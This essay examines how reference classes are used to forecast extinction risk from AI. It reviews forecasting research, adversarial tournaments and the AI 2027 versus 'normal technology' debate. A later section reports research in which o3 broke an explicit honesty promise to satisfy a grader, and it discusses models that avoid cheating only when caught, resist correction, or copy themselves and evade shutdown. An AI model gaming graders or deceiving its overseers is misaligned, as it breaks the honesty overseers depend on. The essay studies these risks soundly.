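Forecasters can also combine several reference classes instead of choosing one. In *Model Combination and Adjustment*, Muehlhauser (2013) recommends weighting the classes by relevance, then adjusting the result for anything special about the case. He compares this to choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. You might consider online reviews, a friend's opinion and the kinds of food you usually like, giving more weight to whichever has best predicted your enjoyment. If you had just eaten a berry that makes sour food taste sweet, you would adjust your forecast to account for it. Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute at the time, also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

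Muehlhauser's case for adjustment includes the example of computer chip speed. Chips had performed each step faster for decades, through several changes of technology, and an outside view would have predicted that this would continue. But problems with power and heat ended the trend in about 2004. One reader suspected that the example relied on hindsight. For another project, Muehlhauser had a researcher go through the industry's reports. The reports included a warning of a "Red Brick Wall" at about the right time, but their targets for chip speed were still much too high. So the inside view was useful here, but less clearly successful than it looks in hindsight.

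Some experiments support using comparisons more carefully. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007), Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions people had made in eight real conflicts. Experts who relied on unaided judgement were right 32 percent of the time, hardly better than the 28 percent expected from guessing. Other experts listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was and noted how it had ended. Green and Armstrong derived forecasts from these lists, and 46 percent were right. The figure rose to 60 percent for experts who could think of at least two similar conflicts and had direct experience of the closest one.

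In *Robust Analogizing and the Outside View* (2012), Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer forecast how much money films would make by weighting the takings of earlier films by how closely people thought each one resembled the new film. These forecasts were more accurate than those based on a single comparison.

These studies are a good reason to write down several comparisons and rate them before making a forecast. They are weaker evidence that the method would work for advanced AI. Pay disputes and romantic comedies have many close precedents, but nobody has direct experience of anything very close to advanced AI, and Green and Armstrong's method worked best when forecasters had direct experience of close comparisons.

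A reader of Muehlhauser's essay cites Monteith and colleagues (2011), who found a flaw in the standard Bayesian way of averaging models. The standard method assumes that exactly one model is right and gives that model increasing weight as data arrive. Monteith and colleagues allowed for a mixture being better than any single model, and their method made more accurate predictions. This seems a sensible way to think about AI, which could resemble an invention in some respects and a new species in others. But if the two methods start from the same average weights, they give the same probability until some data arrive, so the improvement doesn't help with a first event.

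### Who sets the weights?

Election forecasters can use earlier elections to learn how much to trust each pollster, and film studios can check their similarity ratings against ticket sales. With advanced AI, there are no results to learn from, so forecasters have to judge how much weight to give each reference class. Freitas-Groff, for example, gave the most weight to the class of more capable species because he thought it was especially apt.

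Green and Armstrong's procedure offers some protection against bias, because the experts only supply the comparisons and ratings, and someone else turns them into a forecast. It would work better if the experts didn't know which answers would lead to which forecast. With AI they nearly always would know, since anyone who has followed the debate knows that the species class leads to the frightening forecast. Forecasters can at least publish their weights so that readers can substitute their own.

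David Manheim, a successful competitor in forecasting tournaments, doubts that weighting reference classes solves the problem. In *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), he tries to forecast the price of Tesla shares, which then stood at $1,800. The shares had cost between $200 and $1,000 for 90 percent of the previous year, so their own history was a poor guide, and other car companies were no better. Manheim concludes that people need a model of how something works before they can tell which past cases are relevant. If share prices move more or less at random from their current level, the relevant history is how far prices tend to move, which a forecaster can estimate from what traders pay for options.

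He also gives the example of Kim Jong Un. North Korean men live to 68 on average, while Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. The best class might be dictators of small nuclear powers who have seen what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, but Kim is its only member.

Manheim recommends considering several models in such cases, and he agrees that weighting them is better than nothing. One reader, dissatisfied with this, offered $100 to anyone who could work out how to choose. Manheim said in the comments that combining a causal model with several classes should work better in difficult fields than searching for better classes.

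For AI, forecasters could use a different reference class for each step on the way to a disaster. One set of records might show how often AI agents pursue goals that nobody gave them, and another how often operators of dangerous machinery catch a fault in time. But forecasters would still need to agree on the steps, and they would have no good records for some of them, such as whether people could stop a system much more capable than themselves.

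### "An event like no other"

Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody should expect these methods to give a usable answer about extinction by AI, because it has no reference class. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they treat this as a matter of degree. They consider the past an excellent guide to a coin toss, a weaker guide to car accidents, and a still weaker one to political events such as a country leaving the euro. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, thinks that even surprises like the collapse of the Soviet Union belong to useful classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction by AI is far less like anything in the past, and that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

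They don't think forecasters can avoid this problem by relying on theory or personal skill. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small impacts to large ones, but there is no such theory for AI. As for skill, experts in a 2022 tournament estimated the risk of extinction by AI before 2100 and had months to persuade one another. The median was 3 percent for AI specialists and 0.38 percent for people with excellent forecasting records, and few participants changed their minds.

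We can't tell from track records which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. We would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell which of the two was better using one common scoring method, and about a trillion using another.

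Theirs is a strong argument against presenting any single percentage as a finding, but they don't follow it consistently. They say that if we must rely on one of the two groups, it should be the forecasters, because research has found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. That research was about other subjects, mainly politics, and they argue elsewhere in the essay that skill in one subject is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction by AI. So they too fall back on a reference class when they have to choose.

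Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to unique events. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him in principle but object to using badly supported numbers to justify policy. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader accepted their test for policies but wanted to add a second test, that a policy should also help if the risk is high. A requirement to report serious AI incidents would probably pass both tests, whereas doing nothing would pass only the first.

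## Whether choosing a class only restates a view of what AI is

If no rule can select a reference class for AI, people may be picking the one that fits what they already believe. Someone who expects AI to pursue its own goals compares it to a new species and estimates a high risk, while someone who expects it to remain a tool compares it to electricity and estimates a low one. If so, the base rate adds nothing, because anyone who knew the forecaster's opinion of AI could have guessed the estimate.

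Choosing a class does partly restate a view of what AI is, because history can't settle how likely AI is to belong with new species instead of past inventions. But history does show how often each outcome occurred within a class. If most large animals had survived the arrival of humans, people who expect AI to have its own goals would have less reason to expect extinction. So base rates could in principle change a forecast, though it is less clear how often they do.

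### Kokotajlo and the phrase "outside view"

In 2021 Kokotajlo, who had written about Cortés and Pizarro the year before, proposed that people stop saying "outside view". He had once urged everyone to use outside views more, but had since heard people apply the phrase to extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, and dismissing a forecast because it sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses still involved a reference class. The outside view got its good reputation from experiments that tested reference classes, but people were treating those results as support for the other methods too.

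He wanted people to name the method they were using. In one of his examples of clearer wording, a person is torn between thinking of AI as a technology and as a new intelligent species. He lists this under analogy, which he describes as similar to a reference class but with lower standards, since the cases can be few and the likeness weak. By that standard, most comparisons people make with AI are analogies, and percentages based on them deserve less trust than Fox's figures for curriculum teams.

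Yudkowsky predicted that people would go on picking whichever class gave the answer they wanted, and would call this "reference class forecasting" instead. Kokotajlo thought the new name would at least prompt listeners to ask which class was used and why it was the best one. Another reader doubted that analogies and reference classes differ in kind, because even someone who predicts this year's Christmas shopping from the last ten years has to judge that this year will be similar, though that judgement is much easier. A third reader thought most intellectuals still pay too little attention to past cases, and that banning a phrase was a roundabout way to settle a disagreement about method.

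Kokotajlo seems right to object to the phrase "outside view", since "the outside view says AI is safe" hides the choice of class. But he said he loved reference classes and wanted people to keep using them, so he wasn't arguing that choosing one only restates a view of what AI is.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested whether such disagreements shrink when people discuss them at length. Its 2022 tournament, which Narayanan and Kapoor cited, brought together 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, with rewards for persuasive arguments. At the end, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

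The institute then ran a smaller study with people who disagreed even more. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe how 22 people spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and talking to one another. Half were sceptics, namely nine superforecasters and two experts. The other half were experts worried about AI, whom the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended. These were the medians:

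| | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
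| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or almost no economy, for a million years. A future in which people survived but lost power didn't count. "Severe harm" was broader, and included the death of half of humanity and a collapse in well-being.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also agreed that very capable AI was coming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both groups accepted that extraordinary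 claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would go on living safely beside something cleverer than themselves.

This is roughly what we'd expect if people choose a class to match their opinion. Some sceptics expected AI to stay more like a tool than an agent and therefore compared its effects to the internet's. Some of the worried experts thought base rates helped little with something so new, although their own side started from the record of extinctions.

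But a base rate did lead at least one expert to change an estimate. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them credited governments and the public with taking the danger more seriously. One moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, and may be no less worried. Another cited a better understanding of how often other animals had died out after humans appeared. That is only one person in 22, but it shouldn't have happened if base rates merely restated opinions.

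The lack of agreement also isn't unique to AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on other disputes. About 34 percent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

Part of the trouble is that the two groups trusted different people. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would think if at least three of five named safety researchers, including Christiano and Ngo, halved their estimates of the risk by 2030. This would have reassured the worried experts a good deal, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't have changed their forecasts.

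Participants also estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2070. The worried experts' median was 43 percent and the sceptics' was 2 percent, and the two groups' ranges didn't overlap. Yet ten people thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that the economy could grow that fast only if AI were under control. So putting AI in a class with the industrial revolution doesn't reveal whether someone is alarmed or relieved.

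The first results from the 2022 tournament count against the expectation of slow change, at least for what AI can do. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a September 2025 follow-up found both groups had badly underestimated AI's progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent chance to test scores that AI then achieved. This is a reason to trust them less about the speed of AI, but a much weaker reason to distrust them about extinction, since someone can be wrong about how soon AI will do difficult mathematics and still be right that it won't cause extinction.

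### What the two camps agree on

Two long essays from April 2025 became the best-known statements of the rival views. In one, Narayanan and Kapoor presented AI as a normal technology. The other, *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, described a future in which AI takes over AI research and then quickly becomes far more capable than people. In September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discussed why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two, or to understand one worldview while committed to another.

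Two months later the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with eleven points of agreement. It grew out of a two-day workshop where members of both sides looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

Their main agreement is that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI, their term for AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and more cheaply. Both sides also think that strong AGI would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. So they put today's AI in the same class, but disagree about when it will stop belonging to it. When they wrote, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, and two of his co-authors gave 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform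 the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

The statement is clearer about what would refute Narayanan and Kapoor than about what would refute their opponents. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI arrives within a decade, their view has failed or is no longer useful. The *AI 2027* team set no such test, but they think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, so if it hasn't arrived by late 2035, that will count against them. They had also moved their median dates back by two to four years since April.

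Much of what we might observe sooner would favour neither side. Both sides expected AI to reach expert scores on most existing tests within a few years, so high scores don't help decide between them. Neither side would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Both promised to develop better measures, and a reader asked each side what evidence from the next two or three years would change its mind the most.

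One expectation they shared already looks doubtful. They wrote that before strong AGI, AI would mostly function as a tool and wouldn't be able to work by itself for long periods. A year later, agents often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day, though they can't do everything people can.

The two sides also agreed that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI the right goals, and that people should treat every AI system as if it might have the wrong ones, a precaution nobody takes with electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept that AI differs from most normal technologies in one way, so their view of AI doesn't come entirely from placing it in that class.

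### What each class should lead us to expect

A class is more than a restatement of opinion if it leads people to expect things that could turn out to be false. This table gives a rough reading of what we should see in AI systems if each comparison is a good one:

| If AI is like | Its goals | Its need for people | Its response to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and general-purpose technologies | It does what people ask, apart from ordinary faults | People have to run and repair it | Fixing a fault gets rid of it |
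| The industrial revolution | – | It needs fewer and fewer workers | – |
| A more capable species | It pursues aims that nobody gave it | It learns to get what it needs by itself | It resists or avoids correction |
| A technologically stronger society | It pursues its own aims, but can bargain | It needs local allies at first | It complies while it is weaker |
| The first intelligent humans | It pursues things that went along with success in training | – | Its behaviour may change while its goals stay the same |

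The evidence on whether AI still needs human supervision is mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan have begun testing agents on real tasks instead of exam-style questions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues report in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that an agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with only two errors, one of which required a person to step in. This is consistent with AI being a tool that still needs supervision, but it also shows that some tasks now need little of it.

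A much more worrying sign would be AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants whether METR or a similar group would find all three abilities by 2030. The sceptics' median probability was 1 percent and the worried experts' was 25 percent. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' median for existential catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. Without it, the worried experts' median for catastrophe would fall from 25 to about 23 percent.

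### Keeping a promise when the grader wants it broken

The best recent evidence about goals comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model could learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second reward-seeking. The two kinds of model act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

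To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what two copies of the same model believed by training each further on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They used training because a capable model might disbelieve preferences stated in its instructions, or recognise a test. They then gave each copy a programming job that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

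The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40 and 24 percent. The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training went on. Later versions also sided with the grader more on average across 14 other programming tests, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others.

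These weren't the models that OpenAI released, and the result may not apply to every model. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported no such effect when the same method was tried on Olmo 3, an open model. One possible reason is a difference in training. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, sets out a fuller theory of why some traits spread during training. It likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, variety favours strategies that work almost everywhere, such as guessing what the grader wants. But nobody has shown that variety in training explains the difference between Olmo and o3.

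The o3 result fits the comparison with human evolution best. Training seems to have given o3 a concern with the grader that usually went along with doing the job properly, much as people's appetites used to go along with having children. The result fits poorly with the comparison to a route planner, which doesn't try to work out who is grading it. It only partly supports the comparison with a new species, because o3 didn't seek land or energy, and it mostly kept its promise when it believed the grader valued honesty.

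Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers two different motives. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or because approval protects some other goal, for example by giving developers no reason to retrain it. A model with the second motive would have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect it. The experiment can't show which of these motives, if either, o3 had.

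This also makes a good response to correction hard to interpret. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a model that could cheat on a programming test but doesn't, because it reasons that the grader would probably notice. It behaves as its developers want, but it might have no reason to do so without the grader. When developers train a model to stop doing something, they may have removed the fault, as with a tool, or only taught the model what gets a good score in that situation.

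Findings like these can change how much weight each class deserves. Suppose two people use only Alexander's classes, with rates of 1 and 93 percent. One gives AI a 35 percent chance of belonging with the successor species, and the other gives it 1 percent, so they estimate the risk of extinction at 33 and 1.9 percent. Both then see an experimental result that they consider three times as likely if AI is like a new species. By Bayes' rule, the first person should raise the chance that AI belongs in that class to 62 percent and the second to 2.9 percent, which raises their estimates of the risk to 58 and 3.7 percent. Both have responded to the evidence in the same way, but the gap between their estimates has grown from about 31 percentage points to 54. Rosenberg and colleagues found the same pattern in a typical pair of opponents, whose gap would widen from about 23 points to 30 if METR did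 find the three dangerous abilities.

### Cockroaches and ground sloths

History can also show that an argument is wrong whatever AI turns out to be. One of the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study asked who would bother to hunt down every last cockroach, and suggested that an AI would have as little reason to exterminate people. But species often die out without anyone wanting them to. The hunters who helped to wipe out the ground sloths probably never set out to do so, and neither did the farmers whose cattle medicine killed India's vultures. The sceptic could still make a different and better argument, that people are as hard to kill as cockroaches.

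The worried side needs similar corrections. One participant argued that an AI might keep people around for a while but would probably discard them once they became obsolete. Horses became obsolete as workers, and their numbers in the United States collapsed, but people kept millions of them for sport and company. Becoming obsolete is therefore not enough to doom a species. An AI might not be as fond of us as we are of horses, but anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why it would have no other reason to keep us.

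Base rates can also show when a number comes from theory. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone can't get this from the large mammals, because a third to a half of them survived, depending on whether we count genera or species. The sceptics' final median of 0.12 percent has the opposite problem. With the Jeffreys prior, a forecaster who had seen no extinctions in n comparable cases would need

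0.5 / (n + 1) = 0.0012

which makes n about 416. Nobody has a list of 416 technologies comparable to advanced AI. The sceptics mostly didn't claim to have one. Several of them argued that extinction would take a long series of steps, each of them unlikely, and multiplying small probabilities soon gives a tiny number. They may be right, but then their confidence depends on that series of steps, and other people can ask whether each step is really needed and whether the steps are as independent as the multiplication assumes.
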